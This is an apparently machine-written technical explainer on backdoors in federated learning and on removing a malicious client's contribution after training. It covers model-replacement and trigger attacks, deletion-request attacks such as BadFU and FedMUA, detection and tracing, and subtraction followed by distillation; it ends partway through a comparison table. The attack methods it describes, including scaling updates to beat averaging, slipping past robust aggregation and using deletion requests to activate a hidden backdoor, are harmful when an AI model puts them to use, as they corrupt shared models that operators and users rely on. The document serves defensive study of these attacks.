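# Removing a backdoor or a client's contribution from a federated model after training

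## Backdoors in federated learning and what removing one means

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without any of them handing over their data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues proposed it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for phones, where typed text and photos make good training data but are too private to collect. Hospitals use it too. AEPD's *Federated Learning* (2025), a briefing from the Spanish and EU data-protection authorities, describes a brain-tumour project in which no single site had enough samples to train a model alone. Each participant is called a client, and a central server usually coordinates the clients.

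Federated learning keeps the data private, but it also lets every client alter the shared model. A malicious client can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen pattern called the trigger. An operator who discovers the backdoor only after training must either discard the model or repair it.

### One round of training

The shared model, or global model, is a long list of numbers called weights; write wₜ for their values at round t. The server picks some clients and sends them wₜ. Each client k trains the model on its own data for a few passes and sends back the change in the weights, Δₖ, which is its update. The server then combines the updates by FedAvg, the weighted average that McMahan and colleagues introduced:

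wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

Here nₖ is the number of training examples at client k, and n is the total across participating clients. A client with 600 of 6,000 examples has a weight of one tenth. The server has to trust the nₖ each client reports, so some implementations weight all clients equally to stop an attacker from gaining influence by overstating its dataset size.

How fast federated training converges depends on how the data are distributed across clients. The data are IID (independent and identically distributed) if each client's share is like a random sample of the whole, and non-IID if the shares differ. McMahan and colleagues tested both cases on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. In the IID version, they shuffled the images and gave 600 to each of 100 clients. In the non-IID version, they sorted the images by digit first, so most clients had only two digits. With the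 same network and settings, training reached 99% accuracy after 20 rounds on the IID data and 229 rounds on the non-IID data. Real clients' data are mostly non-IID, since the data on one person's phone differ from the data on the average phone.

### How one client plants a backdoor

Suppose ten clients train a digit classifier and one of them is malicious. The attacker copies some of its own images, paints a 3×3 white square in the corner of each copy, and relabels every copy "9". *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (2025) uses this attack on MNIST. The attacker also trains on the original images with their correct labels. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* that this mixture teaches the model to associate the wrong label with the pattern, whereas training on the altered images alone might also make it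 misclassify ordinary digits.

Clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test inputs without the trigger, and ASR is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's label. In *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues ran the ten-client case on MNIST with an attacker who wanted the model to read a "1" as a "9". The trained model scored 98.9% on both measures, so checking clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the backdoor.

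Averaging works against the attacker, though. With ten equally weighted clients, each update counts for a tenth. If x is the backdoored model that the attacker has trained locally, sending the plain difference x − wₜ moves the global model only a tenth of the way towards x. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, found that averaging cancels most of such a contribution and that the model soon forgets the rest. An attacker who multiplies the difference by ten gets a different result:

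wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (1/10) · 10(x − wₜ) + (1/10) · (the other nine updates) ≈ x

The approximation holds when the model has nearly converged, because the honest updates are then small and roughly cancel out. The attacker's model then replaces the global one, which is why the attack is called model replacement. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that one scaled update in a single round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100%, with no effect on accuracy in the main task. In their 2020 experiments, Wu and colleagues found that the honest updates did not fully cancel, and they replaced the factor N, the number of clients, with an adjustable one between 1 and N.

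An attacker with enough rounds can implant a backdoor without scaling its updates. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, gave the attacker 10 of 100 clients, which sent unscaled poisoned updates whenever the server selected them. After 300 rounds on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a fixed-pattern trigger had an ASR of 58%. The attack then stopped and honest training continued for another 300 rounds. The ASR stayed above 50% for 263 of those rounds, but for only 48 on a handwriting dataset, so further training may remove a backdoor, but an operator cannot rely on it.

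### Why the server does not catch it

The server cannot check the attacker's images because federated learning is designed to keep clients' training data hidden from it. It receives only weight changes, and a list of a million numbers does not explicitly show that the model will label images with a white square as "9". Many systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined result of a round, not each client's update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that the server then cannot tell whether a round contained a malicious update or who sent it.

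When the server can see each update, it can look for unusual ones, but non-IID data make honest clients' updates look unusual too. Dao and colleagues measured how much of the fixed-pattern backdoor survived several alternatives to FedAvg on CIFAR-10. The median rule takes the middle value for each weight, and trimmed mean drops the extremes before averaging. Norm clipping caps the size of an update. Krum keeps the update closest to its neighbours, and robust learning rate reverses the change to a weight when too few clients agree on its direction.

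| Rule for combining updates | ASR after repeated, unscaled updates (%) | ASR after one round of scaled updates (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg (no defence) | 58.2 | 99.4 |
| Median | 59.5 | 49.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 0.8 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 0.0 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 75.8 |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3 | 0.0 |

Trimming and clipping work against scaled updates because those updates are large. Unscaled updates look normal, and trimmed mean did worse against them than no defence. Krum has the opposite weakness. It fails against scaled updates when several colluding clients send them, because those updates are similar and Krum favours updates that are close to one another. Robust learning rate looks good in both columns, but under the repeated attack the ASR against it reached 100% at some point in the run, and the backdoor lasted 97 rounds after the attack ended.

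Detectors meant to discard malicious updates did little better. FLAME caught 11.5% of the malicious updates and left an ASR of 84%. The best, a variant of Krum, caught 83% and reduced the ASR to 12%, but the experimenters had given it the expected number of attackers in each round. Against IBA, an attack that optimises its trigger instead of fixing it in advance, every detector left the ASR at 100%.

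Defences can also come too late, because defenders build new ones in response to known attacks. By the time a defence exposes a malicious client, that client may have taken part in many rounds, or training may be over. Wu and colleagues set out to address such cases in their unlearning paper. They assume that somebody has already identified the attacker, which is itself a hard problem.

### Erasing a contribution and erasing a behaviour

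"Removing" a malicious client can mean erasing its contribution, so that the model is as it would have been had the client never joined, or erasing a behaviour, so that the white square no longer produces a "9". Researchers call removing the effect of chosen clients or data without full retraining federated unlearning. Much of that literature uses backdoors to test whether a contribution has gone, which makes the two goals easy to confuse.

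The first goal may also be a legal requirement, even when no attacker is involved. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people have their personal data erased in certain cases, such as when they withdraw consent, and Velli (2024) notes that a supervisory authority can also order deletion on its own initiative if the processing was unlawful. This right can apply to the model as well as the dataset. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting those data from it is insignificant. AEPD gives a similar warning about federated updates and the models they produce.

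A client's influence also persists after the client leaves. Romandini, Mora and colleagues (2024) found in *Federated Unlearning* that global models perform markedly better on data from clients that took part in training, and that this advantage fades very slowly after a client drops out.

The legally required response is unsettled. In *Models in the dark*, Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) report that retraining without the data is widely considered the most compliant option, and that some legal scholars read Article 17 as giving people a right to demand it. The French authority, CNIL, considers that the very high cost of retraining can justify refusing to do it. It is clearer that filters, which block certain inputs or outputs while the model runs, do not count as unlearning, because the data's influence remains in the weights.

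A filter that rejected every image with a white square would therefore meet the second goal but not the first. The same is true of a repair inside the model. Wu and colleagues reduced average ASR on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, from 99.7% to 1.9% by disabling neurons and limiting extreme weights. Their procedure does not target what the model learned from the attacker's correctly labelled images, so that learning presumably remains. If the removed client is honest and never used a trigger, ASR cannot be used to measure whether its contribution has gone.

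Conversely, a client's contribution can be removed while the backdoor remains. Suppose two of the ten clients collude and use the same white square. The operator finds one of them and retrains from the start without it. That client's contribution is gone, but the square still produces a "9" because the accomplice also trained the model on it. Some triggers work without an accomplice. Dao and colleagues observed that optimised triggers could reach an ASR of 60% on CIFAR-10 before the attacker had poisoned anything. Such triggers exploit features that an ordinary model already associates with the target class, so removing a client cannot stop them from working.

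### The retrained reference

To judge whether a contribution has gone, one needs to know what the model would look like without it. The retrained reference is that model: the operator starts again from fresh weights and runs the whole of training without the removed client. Romandini and colleagues state the aim of unlearning in these terms. Let wᵘ be the weights after removal and wʳ those of the retrained reference. Removal succeeds if

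KL(g(wᵘ), g(wʳ)) < ε

where g is anything an observer might compute from the weights, KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and ε is a small tolerance. The comparison is between distributions because training is random, and two honest retrainings would not give identical weights either. With the divergence at zero the two are indistinguishable. Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks*, call exact unlearning, meaning retraining, the "gold" standard, and class the cheaper methods as approximate.

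Retraining without the attacker is the standard for comparison because a model cannot retain what it never received. Even a retrained model can have an ASR above zero, because some of its ordinary errors happen to match the attacker's label. In the unlearning experiments of Wu and colleagues, models retrained without the attacker had an ASR of 0.3% on MNIST, about 4 to 5% on CIFAR-10, and 8.9% on film reviews where the trigger was a sentence. An ASR of 4% is therefore a good result for a repaired CIFAR-10 model.

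Clean accuracy should also be compared with that of the reference model. If the removed client was the only one with examples of some class, the reference will be worse at that class too, so the loss is not a flaw in the removal method.

Retraining without the attacker takes a lot of computation because the honest clients have to compute their updates again. Deleting the attacker's updates from the record and adding up the others is not enough, because from the second round on, every honest client started from a model that the attacker had already changed, and would otherwise have computed different updates. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Federated Unlearning*, call this knowledge permeation.

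McMahan and colleagues needed 2,000 rounds with ten clients each, or 20,000 training runs on clients' devices, to bring a small CIFAR-10 network to 85% accuracy. They expected phones to volunteer only while charging and on unmetered wi-fi, and so to join only a few rounds a day. Some of the original clients will have left for good by the time the model is retrained, and a second deletion request means retraining from scratch again.

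### Distillation and pruning

Removal methods that need less computation borrow two older techniques. One is knowledge distillation, which trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. If the teacher gives an image 70% for "9" and 25% for "4", the student learns more than it would from the label "9" alone. Dividing the teacher's raw scores by a number above 1, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities makes the probabilities more even, so the smaller ones count for more. Distillation needs inputs but no labels, so a server can run it on proxy data, which is data it holds that did not come from the clients. A backdoored model can serve as the teacher because, Wu and colleagues argue, it behaves like a clean model on inputs without the trigger, which leaves the student no backdoor behaviour to copy. However, Dao and colleagues regard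 the assumption that a server has proxy data as contrary to the privacy that federated learning promises.

Pruning sets chosen weights or whole neurons to zero. It is used against backdoors because triggers tend to activate neurons that clean inputs leave dormant, an observation Wu and colleagues take from earlier work on centrally trained models. The standard procedure runs clean inputs through the model, records each neuron's average activation, and removes neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy on a validation set falls below a chosen limit. A federated server does not have the clients' clean inputs, so it must rely on clients, possibly including the attacker, to report which neurons are dormant.

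## Before removal: finding the source and checking what the server holds

Most removal methods require the operator to know which clients were malicious and to have some record of what they sent. So before choosing a method, the operator has to find out who planted the backdoor, what the server kept during training, and which clients will help. If a client has asked for its own contribution to be removed, the operator also has to consider whether the request is an attack.

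### Detecting malicious clients from their updates

*Kick Bad Guys Out!* (2023) describes a simple detector in which the server scores how suspicious each client's model looks. It then applies the three-sigma rule, discarding models whose scores are more than three standard deviations from the average.

Other detectors compare clients' updates with a trusted reference. *FedUP* (Romandini, Borcea and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FLTrust, in which the server keeps its own clean dataset and assigns more trust to clients whose updates resemble the one it computes from that data. Many servers have no such dataset and can only compare clients with one another, for instance by clustering their updates.

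Comparing clients with one another usually requires an honest majority. Suppose six of ten clients are malicious and send similar updates. A clustering algorithm will find two groups, but the server can't tell from the updates which group is honest. If it keeps the larger one, it discards the four honest clients. Romandini and colleagues assume that attackers make up less than half of clients because their removal method, FedUP-pruning, depends on a detector for its list of malicious clients. The detector in *Mitigating Malicious Attacks in Federated Learning via Confidence-aware Defense* (2024), which uses confidence scores for each client's model, is an exception to the honest-majority requirement. It outperformed existing defences in tests with 25%, 50% and 75% malicious clients.

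Detection can still fail when most clients are honest. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, tested FLDetector, which flags clients whose updates are inconsistent from one round to the next, on the premise that honest clients follow the training algorithm while attackers make their updates up. With 20 malicious clients out of 100 and unscaled updates, FLDetector classified 96% of clients correctly on MNIST but only 40% on CIFAR-10. Against ALIE ("a little is enough"), an attack that computes its updates by solving an optimisation problem, it flagged all the honest clients and none of the malicious ones on three image datasets. Jia and colleagues argue that FLDetector cannot in principle catch an attacker who poisons only the training data and then follows the algorithm. The white-square attacker does this when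 sending unscaled updates.

Newer detectors do better against known attacks. In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), one version of the SafeFL detector classified 96 to 100% of clients correctly under a backdoor attack with scaled updates. But under an adaptive attack, the accuracy of FLAME, FLDetector and FLTrust fell to between 70% and 85%. At that accuracy, a detector misclassifies 15 to 30 of every 100 clients, and each honest client it flags loses its contribution too.

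### Tracing the attacker from one misclassified input

The first sign of a backdoor is often a strange error after the model is in use. Jia and colleagues' method, FLForensics, traces one such error back to the clients that caused it. This requires the server to save the global model and every client's update at regular checkpoints during training, by default every tenth round.

Let x be the misclassified input, say a "1" with a white square, and let y be the attacker's label, "9". The loss ℓ(x, y; w) is low when a model with weights w confidently assigns y to x. Each client i gets an influence score:

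sᵢ = − Σₜ αₜ ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ) · Δᵢ,ₜ

The sum runs over the checkpoints in which client i took part, Δᵢ,ₜ is its update in round t, and αₜ is the server's learning rate. The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, so each term estimates how much the loss would have fallen if the server had applied that client's update alone. A client that helped train the model to classify this image as a "9" gets a high score.

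An honest client whose data are mostly nines also scores high, because its updates push the model towards predicting "9" for any input. FLForensics therefore computes a second score, sᵢ′, using the same label but an input without the trigger, which can be random noise. The honest client scores high on both inputs, while the attacker scores high mainly on the one with the trigger. The server clusters clients by the two scores, keeps the clusters whose average sᵢ is positive, and flags those where sᵢ′ is small relative to sᵢ.

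Across five datasets and three attacks, FLForensics classified between 95% and 100% of clients correctly. Without its second score, it wrongly flagged 10 of the 80 honest clients on CIFAR-10. In its worst CIFAR-10 case, the full method missed 2 of the 20 attackers, but retraining without the other 18 still reduced ASR from 17.4% to 5.6%. When attackers made up 40% of all clients, it missed 5% of them. Jia and colleagues did not test a malicious majority.

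An attacker can hide by attacking less often, but this makes the attack less effective. When each malicious client attacked in only a fifth of rounds, chosen at random, FLForensics missed 35% of them, and the attack success rate fell to 20%.

A more practical danger is starting from an input that the model misclassified through ordinary error rather than because of a trigger. The method will still flag some clients as malicious, because its cut-off for "small relative to sᵢ" is the ratio of sᵢ′ to sᵢ across all the positive clusters combined, and at least one cluster must always fall at or below that ratio. Jia and colleagues suggest first checking whether the two scores differ at all. In a sample of 50 each, this check correctly identified 96% of triggered inputs and 98% of ordinary errors.

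If neither detection nor tracing works, the operator can use only methods that do not require knowing which client is responsible, such as neuron pruning and some kinds of corrective training.

### What the server has kept

The server has to decide what to store before training begins, since it cannot know which client it will later need to remove. The CIFAR-10 experiment by Jia and colleagues gives an idea of the cost. They stored 150 check points with 100 clients each in 15.2 GB, or about 1 MB per update. At that rate:

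- Keeping every update from all 1,500 rounds would take about 150 GB.
- Keeping a running sum for each client would take about 0.1 GB.
- Keeping only the last round would also take about 0.1 GB.

The network in that experiment was small, and storage grows in proportion to the size of the model.

To rebuild the model, the server needs a full history of global models and client updates. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes how the server returns to the initial model and repeats training without the removed clients. The server uses this history to estimate what each remaining client would now send, and asks clients for exact updates when an estimate looks unreliable. The remaining clients must therefore be reachable, and any undetected attacker among them can interfere with the rebuilding.

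The 2024 survey by Romandini and colleagues lists two requirements for subtraction: a full history of updates and a way to tell which client sent each one. But the server subtracts only the total of the removed client's updates, so a running sum for each client should be enough. Each update has to be multiplied by its weight in the average before it is added to the sum, because that weight, nₖ / n, changes with the clients selected in each round. After the subtraction, the server repairs the model by distillation, which requires proxy data but no help from clients.

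FedUP-pruning needs only the weights that both malicious and honest clients sent in the last round before removal. The server compares the two sets of weights, sets some weights to zero, and runs a few recovery rounds with the remaining clients.

A server that stored nothing from training can still attempt removal by modifying the current model. It needs data, either its own or the clients', and sometimes help from the client being removed. In FedU, for example, the client that wants its data removed estimates the data's influence and subtracts it from its own update. This may work for a hospital withdrawing consent, but an attacker has no reason to do it honestly.

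### How secure aggregation gets in the way

Even a server with unlimited storage may have no individual updates to store, because secure aggregation can hide them. *Guaranteeing Data Privacy in Federated Unlearning with Dynamic User Participation* (2024) explains the usual method, which hides each update by adding or subtracting random numbers called masks. Suppose client A has a weight change of 0.3 and client B has one of 0.5. They agree on a secret mask of 7.1, which A adds and B subtracts. The server receives 7.4 and −6.6, which reveal nothing individually, but the masks cancel when it adds them, giving the correct sum of 0.8. With more clients, every pair shares a mask. The clients also give one another pieces of their secrets so that the server can still recover the sum if a client drops out.

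The server can still run FedAvg, but it cannot keep a running sum for one client or compare malicious clients' weights with honest ones. This rules out subtraction, the usual ways of rebuilding, and FedUP pruning. Detection and tracing also fail, so even an operator willing to retrain from scratch would need another way to identify the attacker.

Turning off secure aggregation creates a privacy risk. Liu and colleagues point out in their survey that anyone with a client's model and the global model may be able to reconstruct that client's images pixel by pixel, or its text word by word. If the full history is held in one place, an intruder could obtain these models for many rounds.

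One way to reduce the conflict is to group clients into clusters and use secure aggregation within each, as in *Guaranteeing Data Privacy in Federated Unlearning with Dynamic User Participation*, so that the server sees one sum per cluster. Another is Starfish, from *Privacy-Preserving Federated Unlearning with Certified Client Removal* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024). Each client splits every number in its update into two random-looking parts that add up to the original, and sends one part to each of two separate servers. The servers can then jointly rebuild the model without either seeing an update. This works only if the servers do not collude, and the privacy guarantee also assumes every participant follows the protocol. Starfish is therefore better suited to removing an honest client that leaves than one that attacked the model.

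### Requirements of each method

The table lists what an operator needs for each family of methods, with full retraining for comparison.

| Method | Attacker's identity | Stored during training | Data on the server | Help from clients | Compatible with ordinary secure aggregation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full retraining | Needed | Nothing | None | Remaining clients, for the whole of training | Yes |
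| Subtraction with distillation | Needed | Removed client's updates, or a weighted running sum per client | Proxy data, labels not needed | None | No |
| Rebuilding from stored updates | Needed | All global models and client updates | None | Remaining clients, in some rounds | No |
| Neuron pruning | Not needed | Nothing | Validation data, to decide when to stop | Clients report which neurons are dormant | Yes |
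| One-shot pruning (FedUP-pruning) | Needed | All client weights from the last round | None | Remaining clients, for recovery rounds | No |
| Corrective training | Depends on the method | Usually nothing | Proxy data, if clients do not do the training | Clients train further, unless the server does | Usually |

### When the deletion request is the attack

Under laws such as the GDPR, a client as well as the operator can start a removal, and the client may ask the server to delete only part of its data. Lu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Badfu*, showed that such a request can activate a hidden backdoor. In the BadFU attack, a malicious client trains on some data that plant the backdoor and other data that suppress it. After training, the client asks the server to delete the suppressing data, which activates the backdoor.

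The simulation had five clients, one of them malicious, with non-IID data. The server carried out the request by full retraining or with FedEraser, which rebuilds the model from stored updates.

| Dataset and network | ASR before the request (%) | ASR after full retraining (%) | ASR after FedEraser (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, small network | 24.1 | 97.0 | 90.4 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 19.9 | 92.0 | 68.6 |
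| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.6 | 99.3 | 90.8 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 11.3 | 91.0 | 49.2 |

Full retraining, the gold standard for removal, gave the worst results because it removed all the suppressing data, as the client had asked, and a model trained without those data has the backdoor. FedEraser removed the data less completely, so more of their protection remained. Clean accuracy changed by less than two percentage points throughout. In this setting, the risk comes from requests to delete part of a client's data, because removing the whole client would also have removed the backdoor data.

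Defences during training did not help. When the server used the median or trimmed mean instead of FedAvg, the attack success rate was even lower before the deletion request, at 1–7%, but rose to 77–96% afterwards. Deletion requests from honest clients did not activate the backdoor.

The setting favoured the attacker, which was one of only five clients and was assumed to hold most of the examples of the target class. The concealment was also imperfect, since the ASR of 20 to 24% on MNIST is far above the 0.3% that Wu and colleagues measured in a model retrained without its attacker. However, an operator can only notice this by testing with the right trigger.

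*FedMUA* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs no trigger. In its example, a group of banks trains a credit-rating model together, and one bank wants the model to give a rival's customer a bad rating. That bank asks the server to remove information from a few carefully chosen records, but manipulates the request so that the model forgets more than it should about people like that customer.

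Chen and colleagues measured success as the share of targeted inputs that the model got wrong after removal. With two malicious clients and malicious requests covering 0.3% of the data, average success on IID data was 91% on a shopping dataset, 84% on MNIST and 93% on CIFAR-10. Ordinary removal caused such errors in fewer than 8% of cases on average. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so an operator who checked only that would not have noticed a problem.

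The attack was weaker on non-IID data, where success averaged 70%, 49% and 84%. It also weakened as more honest clients joined. With one attacker among 20 clients, success was only 10% on MNIST but above 60% on CIFAR-10.

### Safeguards for the removal itself

Chen and colleagues noticed that malicious requests produced unusually large updates in the first rounds of removal. Their defence flags updates larger than the upper quartile and multiplies them by a small factor. With a factor of 0.1, the attack's success rate fell to 35% on the shopping data and 15% on MNIST, but was still 58% on CIFAR-10. Taken literally, the rule also shrinks about a quarter of all updates even when nobody is attacking, and the server has to see individual updates to apply it.

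Lu and colleagues suggest defending against BadFU by comparing the data in a deletion request with ordinary training data and rejecting requests that look suspicious. They did not test this, and it is hard to reconcile with federated learning, where the server is not supposed to see the data. They also suggest adding random noise during removal, which would reduce accuracy, and checking the model for backdoors before sending it back to clients. Checking the model is sensible but requires a good detector, and Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector, missed the hidden backdoor in their CIFAR-10 model and raised a false alarm on a clean model.

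Attackers can also abuse removal by triggering it repeatedly. Every removal damages the model a little, and if the next one comes before the model has recovered, training never stabilizes. Romandini and colleagues therefore set a minimum number of rounds between removals in FedUP-pruning. They suggest about ten, because the model usually recovered within a few rounds in their experiments. Clients cannot start a removal themselves, and if the server detects more attackers during the waiting period, it removes them together when the period ends. But this means a newly discovered backdoor may stay active until then. A rate limit also would not stop BadFU, which needs only one request.

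Some safeguards conflict. Ng and colleagues recommend keeping secure aggregation, authentication and consistency checks running during removal, because attackers may use that phase to send poisoned updates or replay old ones. But with secure aggregation on, the server cannot look for unusually large updates. *EFU* (2025) goes further and encrypts updates so that the server can neither skip a removal nor tell it apart from ordinary training. This protects honest clients from a server that ignores their requests, but it also prevents the server from screening removals or limiting how often they happen.

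## Subtracting the attacker's updates and repairing the model by distillation

FedAvg builds the global model by adding up updates, so the most direct way to remove a client is to subtract its updates. This damages the model, because the honest clients computed their updates on top of the attacker's, so the server then repairs it by distillation. Wu, Zhu and Mitra (2022), in *Federated Unlearning with Knowledge Distillation*, proposed these two steps for removing any client, and planted backdoors only to test whether the removal had worked. Wu and colleagues (2024) presented the same procedure as a defence against backdoors, a use that the evidence supports better than removing clients in general.

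### The subtraction

Suppose that N clients take part in every round and that the server weights them equally. Let w₀ be the initial model, wₘ the model after the last round, m, and Δᵢ,ₜ the update from client i in round t. Each round adds the average of the N updates, so

wₘ = w₀ + Σₜ (1/N) Σᵢ Δᵢ,ₜ

Call the attacker client a. One option is to drop it and average the other N − 1 updates in each round. But dividing by N − 1 instead of N makes every honest update count for more, by 11% when there are ten clients. Wu and colleagues point out that this would change the model considerably even if the attacker had sent almost nothing. They instead treat the attacker as a client that took part in every round and always sent an update of zero. The honest updates keep their weight of 1/N, and only the attacker's share disappears:

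wᵘ = wₘ − (1/N) Σₜ Δₐ,ₜ + Σₜ εₜ

The last term is the accumulated error from knowledge permeation, the attacker's influence on later honest updates. Each εₜ is the correction that round t would need for this influence. It is zero in round 1, when everyone starts from w₀, and tends to grow because each round inherits the discrepancies of earlier rounds. Wu and colleagues know of no way to calculate the error term without retraining, so the server leaves it out and computes only wₘ − (1/N) Σₜ Δₐ,ₜ. If the server samples clients or weights them by dataset size, the attacker's actual weight in each round replaces 1/N.

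### One weight, ten clients, three rounds

In an invented example, a model has a single weight that starts at 0. A value of 1 best fits the data of each of nine honest clients, and a value of 3 best fits the attacker's data. In each round, every client moves the weight halfway from its current value to the value that best fits its own data.

| Round | Weight at start | Each honest update | Attacker's update | Average of all ten | Weight at end |
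| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.15 | 1.05 |

The attacker's updates add up to 3.75, and a tenth of that is 0.375. The subtraction gives 1.05 − 0.375 = 0.675.

If the attacker had sent zeros, the weight would have gone to 0.45, then 0.70, then 0.83. The missing 0.16 is the error term. Because the attacker was pushing the weight up, the honest clients sent smaller updates. In round 3 they sent 0.05 each, when they would otherwise have sent 0.15. The subtraction removes the attacker's updates but does not make up for this reduction in the honest clients' updates.

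Retraining with only the nine honest clients would give 0.875. Dropping the attacker from each average, the option Wu and colleagues rejected, gives 0.75, which is closer to 0.875 than their formula's result. Treating the attacker as silent, as their formula does, is therefore not always more accurate, but it changes only the attacker's share.

A real network has such errors in millions of weights, and layers that clients trained to work together no longer do. In 2022, Wu and colleagues tried the subtraction on MNIST after different numbers of training rounds. Accuracy never exceeded 60% and tended to be slightly lower after more rounds.

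### The repair

In the distillation step, the backdoored global model is the teacher and the damaged, subtracted model is the student. The server runs both on each proxy input xₚ and adjusts the student to reduce this loss:

L = Σₚ [ α T² · KL( σ(t(xₚ)/T), σ(s(xₚ)/T) ) + (1 − α) · CE( s(xₚ), yₚ ) ]

Here t(xₚ) and s(xₚ) are the raw scores that the teacher and the student give each class. The softmax function σ turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The first part of the loss is the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's probabilities. The second part is the cross-entropy (CE), which is large when the student gives the correct label yₚ a low probability. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of each part.

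T is the temperature. With raw scores of 4, 2 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%, and a temperature of 4 gives 51%, 31% and 19%. Dividing by T also weakens the training signal, and the factor T² compensates for this. After the repair, the server sets the temperature back to 1.

If the proxy data have no labels, the server sets α to 1 and the second part disappears. Wu and colleagues did this in all their 2024 experiments. The clients take no part in the repair, so the attacker can no longer scale its updates or choose how many triggered images to include. In the 2022 MNIST run, accuracy recovered within five passes over the proxy data, and the ASR stayed at 0% throughout.

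### Results with one attacker

The 2024 experiments used ten clients with IID data, including one attacker that took part from the first round. The proxy dataset came from the same source as the clients' data and had as many examples as one client's dataset. An operator would rarely have proxy data that match the clients' data this closely.

Besides the image sets already described, Wu and colleagues used GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images. The attacker wanted the model to read a stop sign as a 120 km/h speed limit. For text, each client fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, on 2,000 reviews from IMDB (films) or Yelp. The trigger was a neutral sentence at the start of a review. Each table cell gives clean accuracy and then ASR, in percent, averaged over five runs.

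| Dataset and network | Backdoored | Retrained reference | After subtraction | After distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, small network | 98.9 / 98.9 | 98.7 / 0.3 | 93.6 / 0.1 | 98.7 / 0.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG9 | 92.1 / 98.9 | 92.4 / 0.0 | 25.9 / 0.0 | 91.9 / 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 84.1 / 96.2 | 84.3 / 3.8 | 32.9 / 0.0 | 84.8 / 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 78.3 / 94.7 | 77.8 / 4.3 | 26.6 / 0.0 | 79.1 / 3.9 |
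| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 78.8 / 86.9 | 77.8 / 4.9 | 37.3 / 0.0 | 79.4 / 4.4 |
| GTSRB, AlexNet | 99.7 / 96.0 | 99.6 / 0.0 | 11.2 / 0.0 | 99.2 / 0.0 |
| IMDB, DistilBERT | 92.4 / 100 | 92.4 / 8.9 | 91.6 / 5.6 | 92.9 / 7.5 |
| Yelp, DistilBERT | 61.4 / 100 | 61.9 / 0.2 | 51.6 / 0.5 | 61.8 / 0.4 |

On most of the image tasks, subtraction left the model close to useless, so its ASR of zero is weak evidence that the backdoor was removed. The ASR after distillation is better evidence, because by then the model works again. It was never more than 0.2 percentage points above that of the retrained reference, and on CIFAR-10 it was slightly below. Clean accuracy after distillation was at most about half a percentage point below the reference.

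Subtraction did much less damage to the film-review model, whose accuracy fell by less than one point, probably because DistilBERT had already learned English before the clients started training it. Fine-tuning probably changed its weights only a little, so the honest updates depended less on what the attacker had sent.

How evenly the data was split among clients made little difference in the only test of it. Wu and colleagues tried several uneven splits of MNIST, and the ASR after distillation stayed below 0.2% each time. They did not repeat the test on a harder dataset.

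### What each step contributes

Continued training without subtraction did little to remove the backdoor. When the honest clients fine-tuned the backdoored model on their clean data, the ASR remained between 76% and 100% on all eight tasks. Clean data contain no triggered inputs, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to the trigger.

Subtraction followed by ordinary training with the honest clients worked about as well as the full method. With VGG16 on CIFAR-10, it reached 84.3% accuracy and an ASR of 0.6%. This combination is the mitigation step of a 2022 method called Never Too Late. Subtraction therefore seems to remove most of the backdoor, and the server can repair the model with either distillation or ordinary training. Distillation has the advantage of not needing the clients, who may have left or deleted their data.

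Wu and colleagues also tried skipping the subtraction and distilling the backdoored model into a student with random initial weights. This worked as well as the full method on MNIST, but larger networks did not recover fully. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 78.6% with VGG16 and 68.4% with MobileNet, 6 and 11 points below the full method.

The fresh student's ASR on GTSRB was 7.5%, compared with zero for both the full method and retraining, although its clean accuracy was still 98.3%. The experiment does not distinguish between two possible explanations: the student was slightly less accurate, so these could be ordinary errors on stop signs, or a little of the backdoor may have passed through distillation.

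The 2024 paper also compares the full method with existing ways to repair a backdoored network. Fine-Pruning prunes dormant neurons and then fine-tunes the rest. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the network and uses it as a teacher, training the original to respond to the same regions of the image. BaEraser reconstructs the trigger and trains the model to forget it. The table gives the change in clean accuracy, then the change in ASR, both in percentage points.

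| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-Pruning | −1.6 / −56.8 | −2.3 / −54.5 | −13.2 / −45.1 |
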